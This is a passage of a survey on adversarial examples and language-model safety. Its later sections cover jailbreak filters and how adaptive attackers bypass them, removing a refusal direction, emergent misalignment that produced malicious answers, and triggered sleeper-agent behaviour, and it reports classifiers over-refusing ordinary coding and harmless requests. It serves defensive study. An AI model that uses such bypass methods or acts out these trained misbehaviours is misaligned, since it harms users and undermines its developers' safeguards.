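| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 150,528 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 150,528 | 97.1% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

In every row, noise several times longer than a successful attack usually left the answer unchanged, so the main claim holds. The percentages also overstate how often noise changes the answer. One picture of a cat counted as flipped at ten times the length because 83 of the 2,000 draws (4.15%) changed the answer, and for one picture of an aeroplane only four draws did.

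The CIFAR-10 medians don't show the large differences between classes. The longest noise flipped the classifier's answer for 6% of test images in the least affected of the nine pairs and 45% in the most affected.

### Where the flat-boundary prediction fails

In the measurements, random noise flipped the classifier's answer much more often than it could if the boundary were flat. When the noise is ten times as long as the adversarial change, a flat boundary would give each draw at most a 1 in 10 million chance of flipping a CIFAR-10 image. At that rate, 2,000 draws should flip at most about one image in 5,000, but they flipped about two in five. For ImageNet, the chance for each draw should be below 10⁻³²⁸, but noise flipped 1.4% or 2.5% of the images.

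Part of the gap may come from the attack, which followed only one gradient and so gives an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. If the boundary is flat but closer than the attack suggests, noise will cross it more often than the recorded distance predicts. A flat boundary would have to lie at about 31% of the recorded distance for the cat and 52% for the aeroplane to explain the rates for these two example pictures. A stronger attack, which recalculates the gradient after each small step, could test whether the boundary is that close.

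The boundary may also curve around the image, so that several directions lead across it. If the boundary lies at the recorded distance in every direction within a k-dimensional space, and changes outside that space have no effect, the cat's rate fits a k of about 19 and the aeroplane's a k of about 12. These estimates are rough, but they agree with Sutton and colleagues' conclusion that the boundary passes close to an image in only one or a few directions.

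A low effective dimension of the images can't explain the gap by itself. The team drew the noise in all 3,072 dimensions, so the part of it pointing towards a flat boundary has the same typical size however few dimensions the images occupy. The gap depends on how the network responds to changes in each direction.

The longest noise was also too large for a local picture of the classifier's boundary to be reliable. In the cat image, it changed each number by about 0.28 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A boundary that looks flat near the original image may bend a lot over that distance.

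### The images that a network confidently calls a cat

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study the whole region of inputs that a network assigns to a class, which they call the network's perceptual manifold. For the class "cat", this region contains every possible image that the network labels a cat with more than 90% confidence.

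They sampled the region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident. They then measured the region's dimension in two ways:

- The participation ratio measures how many directions share the variation between samples. If k directions vary equally and the rest do not vary at all, it is k. If one direction has 98% of the variance and two others have 1% each, it is only 1.04.
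- The nearest-neighbour estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a high dimension, these distances are almost equal. With a limited number of samples, the method underestimates high dimensions.

For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio of a class region was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of one class. Nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension were at least 500 for the network's class region and about 20 for real images. The images that the network confidently classifies as cats mostly look like random noise to a person.

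If a region extends in almost every direction, any image is likely to be close to it. Salvatore and colleagues make this precise for a region shaped like an ellipsoid with d dimensions, in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the region is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R measures the ellipsoid's size. The first term counts the directions in which the region has no extent. For CIFAR-10, it is about 509 when d is 20 but only 2 when d is 3,060. A picture of a dog may therefore need only a small change to enter the cat region.

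The team tested this explanation by comparing 18 networks. None correctly classified more than about three-quarters of CIFAR-10 images under attack, and the least robust misclassified all of them. The more robust networks had class regions of lower dimension, and random images lay further from those regions. The dimension, measured by participation ratio, fell to about 250 in the most robust networks, still about 25 times the figure for real images.

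In one of these networks, the samples for three classes began to look like real animals, with participation ratios of 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer. In a less robust network, where every class had a ratio of at least 1,397, the samples still looked like noise.

The same pattern appeared with larger images. An ordinary ImageNet network had class regions of more than 130,000 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real images. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, produced regions about as large for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

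The correlation across networks does not establish that high dimension causes the vulnerability. None of the networks had been trained specifically to reduce the dimension of its regions, and training against attacks may change both the dimension and the robustness. The measurements are also linked, because samples that start as random noise and move only a short distance to reach a region keep most of the noise's variation, which automatically gives a high participation ratio. A stronger test would be to reduce the dimension directly and check whether robustness improves.

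### Real but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) offer a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that images contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that help predict the right label. A network trained only for accuracy learns to use these patterns, and an attacker can alter them without visibly changing the picture.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment in which researchers altered pictures slightly so that a network mistook each for another class, then labelled each picture with that wrong class. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified ordinary, correctly labelled images much better than chance. The slight changes must therefore have carried some real information about the classes.

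Salvatore and colleagues object that if particular fragile features were the only cause of these flips, robust networks would just ignore those features, but the whole region assigned to a class shrinks instead. They also think that accepting such features means giving up on making machine vision resemble human vision.

The two accounts can both be partly right. In the model of two overlapping balls, the position along the line between the centres is a real feature, and the only one the classifier can use. It gives almost perfect accuracy, yet changing it by 0.1 reverses the classifier's answer. If networks depend on features like this, making them robust may reduce their accuracy on ordinary images. If their class regions also include large areas that look like noise to people, shrinking those areas need not have the same effect.

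### Fixing one adversarial example

A corrector is poorly suited to adversarial examples. Suppose an engineer wants to restore the label "dog" to the altered photograph that the network classified as a butterfly. In the later layers of the network, the photograph's feature vector is probably close to those of real butterflies because of the attack. A corrector that changes the photograph's label to "dog" may therefore also mislabel photographs of real butterflies as dogs.

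The engineer could instead compare pixels and answer "dog" for any image within a small distance of the original photograph. This would stop every small attack on that photograph and almost never affect another picture. But it would not protect a new photograph, even of the same dog. In the CIFAR-10 test, about 90% of images were vulnerable, so the engineer would need a separate rule for nearly every future image before seeing it.

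Blocking changes in directions close to the attacker's doesn't help much either. Suppose the attacker used the shortest change that flips the answer, and a patch blocks every change within 37 degrees of it. With a flat boundary, a change at 38 degrees still works if it is 27% longer.

A patch might work better against a single change that the attacker reuses on many images, since recognising that change could protect all of them. However, the attacker can calculate a new change after each fix.

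### Adding noise during training

A broader approach is to add random noise to the training images, so that the network learns to give the same answer throughout the area around each image. Sutton and colleagues tried this on the nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The table shows their average results on test images for noise drawn from balls of three sizes.

| Maximum length of training noise | Accuracy | Open to attack | Average length of successful attack |
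|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| 3.2 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 0.51 |
| 16 | 88.1% | 93.0% | 0.87 |
| 32 | 84.7% | 90.7% | 0.99 |

Even the strongest noise did not reduce the share of images open to attack, and it lowered accuracy by almost nine percentage points. The slightly longer attacks in the last row may not be an improvement, because Sutton and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images. They point out that a less accurate network is most likely to misclassify the images nearest the boundary, which would exclude those images from the test.

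The weakest noise appears to have made the networks easier to attack. It may instead have made the gradient a better guide, so the attack found the nearest boundary more accurately.

Training with random noise fails because the noise almost never gives the network an example of a harmful change. Adding noise after an attack also seldom restores the right answer. On CIFAR-10, if an attack moves an image a distance ε past a flat boundary, random noise of length 10ε has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of moving it back.

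Randomised smoothing is a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers, which gives a new classifier with a provable degree of robustness. Sutton and colleagues argue that noise-based methods need exponentially many samples in high dimensions. This objection is strongest when an engineer uses noise to search for weaknesses in the original network. Smoothing does not need to find rare harmful changes, but its noise must be strong enough to affect the answers, and noise this strong can reduce accuracy.

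### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces random changes with changes chosen to cause errors. The engineer repeatedly attacks the current version of the network and trains it to classify the altered images correctly. As the network changes, the attack finds new weaknesses. This retraining alters the original network, which a corrector would leave intact, but it can address a whole family of attacks instead of one recorded failure.

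Researchers usually define the allowed changes by limiting how much an attacker can alter each pixel value. The standard limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under any change within that limit. Since nobody can try every change, researchers estimate robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a collection of strong attacks. A stronger attack may later show that the true figure is lower.

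*VanillaBench* (2026) reports robust accuracies of 27–64% on CIFAR-10 for networks designed to resist attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) evaluated ten networks from a public leaderboard, which scored between 43.21% and 70.69%. One of the networks that Salvatore and colleagues studied scored 71.07%. An ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images scored zero.

These gains are much larger than those from training with noise, but even the network that scored 71.07% failed on more than a quarter of the images. *VanillaBench* compared robust networks with ordinary networks of the same design and found that the robust ones were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. This loss of accuracy may depend on the kind of attack. With a limit of 0.5 on the total length of the change, some robust networks were at least as accurate as the ordinary network used for comparison.

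Researchers are still improving the method. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an addition to the network that raised one network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.99% but modestly lowered its ordinary accuracy.

Adversarial training can also generalise badly to new images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls as training continues. An engineer who checked only the training images would miss this decline. In one experiment, the training algorithm first reduced its step size at the hundredth pass through the data, and robust test accuracy peaked soon after.

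More training data may help classifiers resist small input changes. Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. In a simple model with d dimensions, the number required grows at least in proportion to √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. This may be why many of the best defences add generated images to their training data.

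A defence against one kind of change may not work against another. A network trained to resist small changes to every pixel may still be vulnerable to large changes to a few. *Auto-ART* tests networks with several measures of a change's size, because testing with only one can miss their worst failures. Higham cites the security researcher Nicholas Carlini as saying that most defences published at leading conferences are "quickly broken".

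### Lowering the effective dimension

Proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable depend on assumptions, and Higham argues that engineers can use those assumptions to design more stable systems. If a proof requires a high dimension, they can measure the intrinsic dimension of the inputs and of each layer, and reduce it where necessary.

Low-dimensional data is not enough to make a classifier robust to small input changes. Real CIFAR-10 images have an effective dimension of only about 10 to 20, yet ordinary networks trained on them have no robust accuracy. The network must also stop responding to changes in the other directions, where real images hardly vary but an attacker can alter them.

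One way to limit such attacks is to reduce every image to a few numbers before classifying it. If a network used only 20 fixed directions, an attacker could change its answer only by changing the image along those directions. This would not guarantee robustness, because the image could still be close to the decision boundary. The network might also lose details it needs to tell the classes apart.

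It would make random testing far more useful, though. If the engineer restricted the noise to the same 20 directions and made it up to twice as long as the shortest harmful change, about 1 in 130 random changes would cross a flat boundary. A test with 2,000 draws would then find about 15 harmful changes, while the same test in 3,072 dimensions would almost certainly find none. Sutton and colleagues suggest that engineers may need to reduce the dimension of images before training with noise can improve robustness.

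## Blocking jailbreaks after they are found

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. The separation theorems don't cover inputs chosen to cause an error, but a jailbreak often has an unusual structure or line of argument that a filter can learn to recognise. So developers can try to block each jailbreak as it appears, though attackers can then vary it.

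People had publicly broken even the best defences within hours of their release, so Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much protection a developer could get by blocking jailbreaks quickly once they are found.

### A filter built from one example

The team protected three language models with an input filter, a smaller language model that checks each prompt before the main model answers it. They then attacked the models with six known types of jailbreak. For each type, the defender received between one and 25 successful examples and had to block new ones. Some of the new jailbreaks used the same method for a different harmful request. Others used an altered version of the method, as an attacker might after a patch.

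The most effective defence works as follows:

1. The developer finds a successful jailbreak, possibly after the model has already answered it.
2. Another language model summarises the method and makes up to 1,000 attempts to write new jailbreaks that use it for other harmful requests.
3. The developer trains the filter on these jailbreaks and an equal number of ordinary prompts.
4. The developer sets the filter's threshold so that it refuses about as many ordinary prompts as before.

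Training a filter on one example of each type of jailbreak reduced the success rate of jailbreaks that used the same methods by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. Every type in the test had at least one example in the training data, so the results don't show how the filter would handle a new type.

Peng and colleagues also tried simpler defences. One used text patterns to detect suspicious wording. With one example of each type of jailbreak, it reduced the success of known methods more than 15-fold, but it worked much less well against altered versions. A linear classifier that used a feature vector of each prompt had the same weakness. The classifier is the closest of these defences to a corrector, but it had to cover all six types with a single boundary, which may have contributed to this weakness.

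All the defences made the models refuse more ordinary prompts. The increase was smallest for the trained filter, partly because step 4 holds its refusal rate nearly constant. The ordinary prompts for both training and testing came from WildChat, so some of the filter's success may reflect familiarity with that collection. WildChat's creators had removed inappropriate content, which probably left few of the borderline requests that a filter is most likely to refuse by mistake.

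### Why generated variants help

When the team trained the filter only on repeated copies of the original examples, 12% of attacks succeeded, counting both known methods and altered versions. When the training set included variants from 1,000 generation attempts per attack type, about 1.3% succeeded. The two training sets were the same size, so the improvement came from the variety of examples.

The feature vector of a single jailbreak prompt reflects the jailbreak method, the harmful request and the exact wording all at once. A filter trained on that prompt alone may learn to recognise the request or the wording, and then miss the same method used with another request. Variants of the prompt keep the method but change the request and wording, so they mostly share the method. Averaging many members of a family of errors helps a corrector in the same way.

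But generated variants all imitate examples the defender has seen, rather than randomly sampling what attackers will write, so they may share accidental features that an attacker can easily drop. This may be why the filter did less well on altered versions. Some generated prompts also lost the harmful request, and training a filter to block these could make it refuse harmless prompts.

The quality of the generator mattered less than the number of variants. Replacing the weakest generator with the strongest, which was about 50 times larger, reduced the success rate of attacks by about 40%, although some larger models did worse than smaller ones. The variants cut the success rate of attacks on the linear classifier by about half, a smaller improvement than for the trained filter.

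### Filters based on categories of harm

A patch built from examples covers only methods that someone has found. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), based mainly at the AI company Anthropic, started instead from the harm they wanted to prevent. They wrote lists of forbidden and permitted topics, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, the forbidden topics include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include explaining school chemistry.

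A language model wrote prompts and answers on all these topics. The team added translations, paraphrases and known kinds of jailbreak, then trained two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer token by token as the model writes it and stops the answer if the score is too high. Different jailbreaks may lead to similar harmful answers, so checking the answer can work even against an unfamiliar one. To cover a new kind of harm, the developer can add a topic and generate more training data.

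The team then paid outsiders to attack a prototype, a practice known as red teaming. About 183 people actively took part, working an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. They looked for a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly every question in a subject, and tested their attempts on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No reported jailbreak produced answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Nobody obtained fully detailed answers to more than six.

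The prototype was too strict for real use because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version, designed to block information about chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation required by 23.7%. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%.

These results come from two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the strict prototype, but the usable version faced only automated tests. The usable version's refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. The increase was larger than average for questions about chemistry.

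### A cheaper successor

Each of the two classifiers checked only part of the conversation, and some attacks got past both in further testing. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two with a single classifier that checks the answer together with the prompt. This cost 50% more to run, so they looked for ways to reduce the cost.

The main reduction in compute came from a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks everything and passes only suspicious conversations to a better one. In the final version, the first classifier is an activation probe, which is small and uses the feature vectors the language model has already computed. The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that answered more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

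| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

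The saving is large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain. If the final design were as vulnerable as the first, testers making 198,000 attempts would still find at most one serious vulnerability about 12% of the time. The final design also refused slightly more traffic than the two before it. At its refusal rate, a service that handles ten million requests a day would refuse about 5,000 of them, in some cases justifiably.

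### Linear probes as correctors

The probe in the final design is a linear classifier, so it is one of the working systems most similar to Gorban and Tyukin's corrector. Like Google's probes for Gemini, it learns its boundary from many labelled examples. It uses the feature vectors from every layer of the model.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training that helped the probe work while the model was still writing. First, they averaged its scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd token would not stop a harmless answer. Second, they gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores. A harmful conversation may begin exactly like a harmless one, and ordinary training would raise the probe's scores on that shared beginning. The weighting lets the probe give the beginning a low score and produce a high score only when the harmful part appears.

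The probe takes very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks when tested on about 7,000 stored conversations from red teamers whose attacks were not in the training data, which was nearly as good as the larger separate classifier. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other.

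In production, the probe flagged about 5.5% of ordinary traffic. A corrector that acted alone at that rate would be useless, but here a flag only triggers a second check. The service with ten million daily requests would run about 550,000 of these checks a day. The cascade avoids some of the trade-off between selectivity and generalisation because the first boundary can cover a wide region while the second classifier limits the side effects.

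### Probes on unfamiliar kinds of input

A probe can fail when the input differs from its training data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes with more than 98% accuracy on familiar data lost 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. The paper attributes this to the probes learning superficial patterns instead of recognising harm.

Google's tests of its cyberattack probes for Gemini show which changes cause trouble. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on short prompts and conversations with several turns, but not on long prompts, jailbreaks or attacks rewritten by another language model. The table compares two linear probes with the design the team chose for further experiments, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to do the same job.

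| Input | Linear probe, average score | Linear probe, highest running average | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attacks missed* | | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Several turns | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Long prompts | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten by a model | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
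| *Harmless input flagged* | | | | |
| Short coding prompts | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long coding prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Security talk over several turns | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The first linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a few harmful sentences in a very long prompt hardly affect the result. The second keeps a running average and uses its highest value. It caught almost all the attacks in long prompts, but it also flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security. A longer text gives the score more chances to rise above the threshold by chance.

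The chosen probe has curved boundaries. It computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and takes the highest average. This design solved most of the problem with long prompts, even though the training data contained none. Another probe trained on long prompts did about as well but cost 22 times as much to train. Even the chosen probe missed more than 40% of the attacks that another model had rewritten.

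Google's team also tried a cascade that used the probe's result when the score was very high or very low, and passed the other cases, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, although the difference was within the margin of uncertainty, and it cost about a fiftieth as much.

### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence on stored attacks can make it look stronger than it is, because those attacks were designed for other targets. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences for language models. The original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. Attacks that were adapted to each defence and given plenty of computing power succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In one set of scenarios, stored attacks beat none of the defences and human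 attackers beat all of them.

This objection applies to Peng and colleagues' results. They designed the altered jailbreaks in advance, without trying to get past the new filter, so an attacker who deliberately searched for gaps could do much better than the 15-fold reduction suggests. The team acknowledges that attackers who know how the defence works may be able to exploit it.

The Constitutional Classifiers faced a harder test because the red teamers could see which attempts failed and try again. For the third design in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the paid programme found no jailbreak that got all eight questions answered in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Kramár and colleagues likewise say that their probes don't significantly reduce the success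 of adaptive attacks.

Sharma and colleagues had a language model write new attacks as training data, which is similar to the adversarial training of image classifiers. This covers more attack methods than waiting for real attacks, but only those the model can produce.

### Making attacks more expensive

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could withstand a strong attacker, but did not try to measure the resources an attack requires. A company may still benefit from a defence that eventually fails, if breaking it takes enough time, skill and money to deter most people.

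A company can make jailbreaking take more effort by closing the accounts of suspected attackers. Suppose each attempt has a 1.3% chance of success, the rate that Peng and colleagues achieved with generated variants, and the company closes an account after ten failures. An attacker would then succeed with about one account in eight. At the 12% rate without variants, an attacker would succeed with nearly three accounts in four. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but a skilled attacker learns from each failure. The company can also use each failure to learn what the attacker is trying.

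Using several layers of defence can help. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme against different versions of their prototype. About 14% succeeded against the model's training alone, 2% when the team added a prompt classifier, and 0.5% when it also added a second classifier. If layers fail independently, their failure rates multiply, so two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%. The benefit is smaller if the layers tend to miss the same attacks, or if the attacker can search for prompts that get past both.

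Partial protection is most useful when an attacker needs many answers. In a simple model of a ten-step scientific process, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting all ten is then only 0.6%, which is why they concentrated on universal jailbreaks. However, the model treats the steps as independent, and an attacker may be able to retry a failed step or make do with a partial answer.

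Fast patching limits how long each jailbreak works. If attackers find a new method every 30 days and the developer needs three days to block it, the system is exposed for about a tenth of the time. Jailbreaks that the developer never hears about keep working much longer. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring for jailbreaks and rewarding people who report them. They warn that patching is not enough when a single harmful answer could cause great damage, because the developer blocks a jailbreak only after it has worked at least once.

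Blocking jailbreaks is also ongoing work, because new ones keep appearing. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023, so that developers can test a filter on attacks that appeared after it was trained. It also studies filters that developers keep retraining as attacks change.

### The Fable 5 patch

In June 2026, a jailbreak led to a patch of this kind in a widely used model. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, with classifiers intended to block help with cyberattacks and other dangerous tasks. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that testers had attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but that it suspected no model could yet resist jailbreaks perfectly. Europa Press reported in *Vulneran la seguridad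 de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) that a researcher had got past the filters within 48 hours of the launch.

A separate report by Amazon researchers had larger consequences. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, writes that their jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic complied by switching it off for all customers. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed were simple and other public models could also find them.

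Anthropic then trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. US government researchers tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The 99% figure applies to the reported technique, and Peng and colleagues' results suggest that altered versions would get through more often. Anthropic seems to expect further jailbreaks, since it now rewards researchers who report them. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared severity scale, which could help developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first.

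Poireault notes that Anthropic admitted the patch's new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fortune (2026) reported that a company spokesperson had already warned users to expect more false alarms as Anthropic adjusted its classifiers to new threats. Even before the patch, independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened every time on one benchmark, ProgramBench.

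These side effects are much more noticeable than the weapons classifiers' 0.05% refusal rate, probably because few ordinary users ask about anything close to making a chemical weapon, while programmers constantly look for faults in code. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks for their study partly because harmful requests in this area closely resemble legitimate security work.

Anthropic describes a similar difficulty in biology, where research on a treatment may require scientists to produce the dangerous compound that causes the disease. The company is adjusting its classifiers to allow more of this work and plans to widen access through programmes for trusted users. If a medical researcher and an attacker send the same prompt, no boundary based on the prompt alone can separate them. Programmes for trusted users add information about who is asking.

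## Training a specific bad behaviour out of a model

Developers also deal with bad behaviour by training the model further, usually on examples of good answers. Filters and probes don't change a model's weights, and a stealth edit targets a single prompt, but further training changes weights that every input uses, so it can affect subjects that never appear in the examples. How far the effect spreads depends on what the feature vectors of different inputs have in common, which the picture of isolated points omits.

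### Insecure code and malicious answers

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on many others. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment.

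According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The teaching version contained the same flawed code, so the flaws alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the malicious intent implied by the original answers made the difference.

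In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment and extended it to bad advice on eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. The team fine-tuned a model on each set, then asked it 44 questions on other matters. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

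Training on any of the sets of wrong answers made the model misaligned, while training on correct answers never did. A model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. When wrong answers were mixed with correct ones, mild misalignment appeared only once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. Wang and colleagues also cite Turner and colleagues, whose model with only 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent.

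The effect also appeared when the team used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and a grader scores them. A score carries far less information than a full written answer, yet rewarding bad answers was enough to make a reasoning model broadly misaligned. This suggests the model already had some general representation of bad behaviour, which the training only had to strengthen.

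### Finding the directions involved

To look for that representation, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each feature vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Their list had 2.1 million directions, many of which correspond to something a person can recognise in the text. They narrowed it down as follows:

1. Measure how strongly each direction appears in the model's feature vectors before and after fine-tuning, and keep the 1,000 most promising of those that grew.
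2. Add each of these directions to the original model's feature vectors and check whether its answers become misaligned.
3. Subtract the most effective ones from the feature vectors of misaligned models and check whether their answers improve.

Of the ten directions that stood out, the most powerful responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team called it the "toxic persona". Several others respond to sarcasm. The growth of the toxic persona direction alone separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

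Wang and colleagues infer that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens the characters who would write such code, because that makes the training answers more probable. Those characters would also give bad medical advice. Some of the reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) found similar directions in four open-weight models. Adding a single direction produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting one in a misaligned model returned the model's behaviour almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these directions, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

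The OpenAI team then tried to reverse the damage from training on insecure code by briefly training the model on correct answers. Fewer than 150 examples of secure code reduced the misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same number of examples of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, although the advice had nothing to do with code.

The repair was incomplete. On a broader set of questions, some bad behaviours were still above their original level after about five times as much training. Good examples from another subject, health advice, removed most of the spread of bad behaviour but less of the original fault. The model repaired with them wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code.

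### Why a weak common component matters

A simple linear model shows how a few good or bad examples can affect so much else. Suppose a score w·x determines how likely a language model is to misbehave on an input with feature vector x. Every vector has length one, and any two have the same cosine, c. One step of training on k examples shifts w by a small multiple of the sum of their vectors. The score of a new input then changes by

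kc / (1 + (k − 1)c)

times as much as the score of a training example.

If c is 0.01, the vectors are less than one degree from perpendicular, and training on one example changes a new input's score by 1% as much as it changes the example's own score. This rises to 59% with 140 examples and 98% with 6,000, because the component the vectors share adds up across examples. The same thing happens when a corrector averages a family of errors.

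The same formula covers harm and repair, which differ only in the sign of the shift. It also shows why ordinary fine-tuning is hard to make selective. Like MEMIT's edits, a shift in w has no threshold, so it affects every input that shares the common component. The percentages are only illustrative, because a real network is not linear and fine-tuning also changes the feature vectors.

### Refusal

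Refusing harmful requests also depends largely on something many inputs share. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they took the difference between the average feature vectors of harmful and harmless requests, which is also the starting point of a Fisher discriminant.

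Removing this direction from a model's feature vectors made the model refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". A shared direction may help explain why safety training on a limited set of requests also covers many others. It also lets anyone who can change the weights weaken refusal on all subjects at once.

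*Minionese* (2026) describes two later findings that complicate this account. Wollschläger and colleagues found that many different directions can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found one direction for recognising harm and another for refusing. A jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, and a probe could detect that representation.

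*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind has its own direction, but pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing bad requests and refusing too many good ones.

### Bad behaviour that returns on cue

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers deliberately trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and found that standard safety training could leave the hidden behaviour in place. This earlier result gives reason to doubt that a little good training removes the cause of bad behaviour, even though it quickly repairs emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues took their coding requests from the same work.

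In *Sleeper Agents*, the researchers planted the trigger on purpose. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that triggers can also arise unintentionally. They fine-tuned OpenAI models on bad examples, applied remedies that other researchers had proposed, and tested the models with and without cues from the bad examples. In one test, the bad examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the cue was a mention of fishing or the sea. When the bad examples were insecure code, the cue was usually an instruction to format the answer as Python.

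| Bad examples and remedy | Model | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
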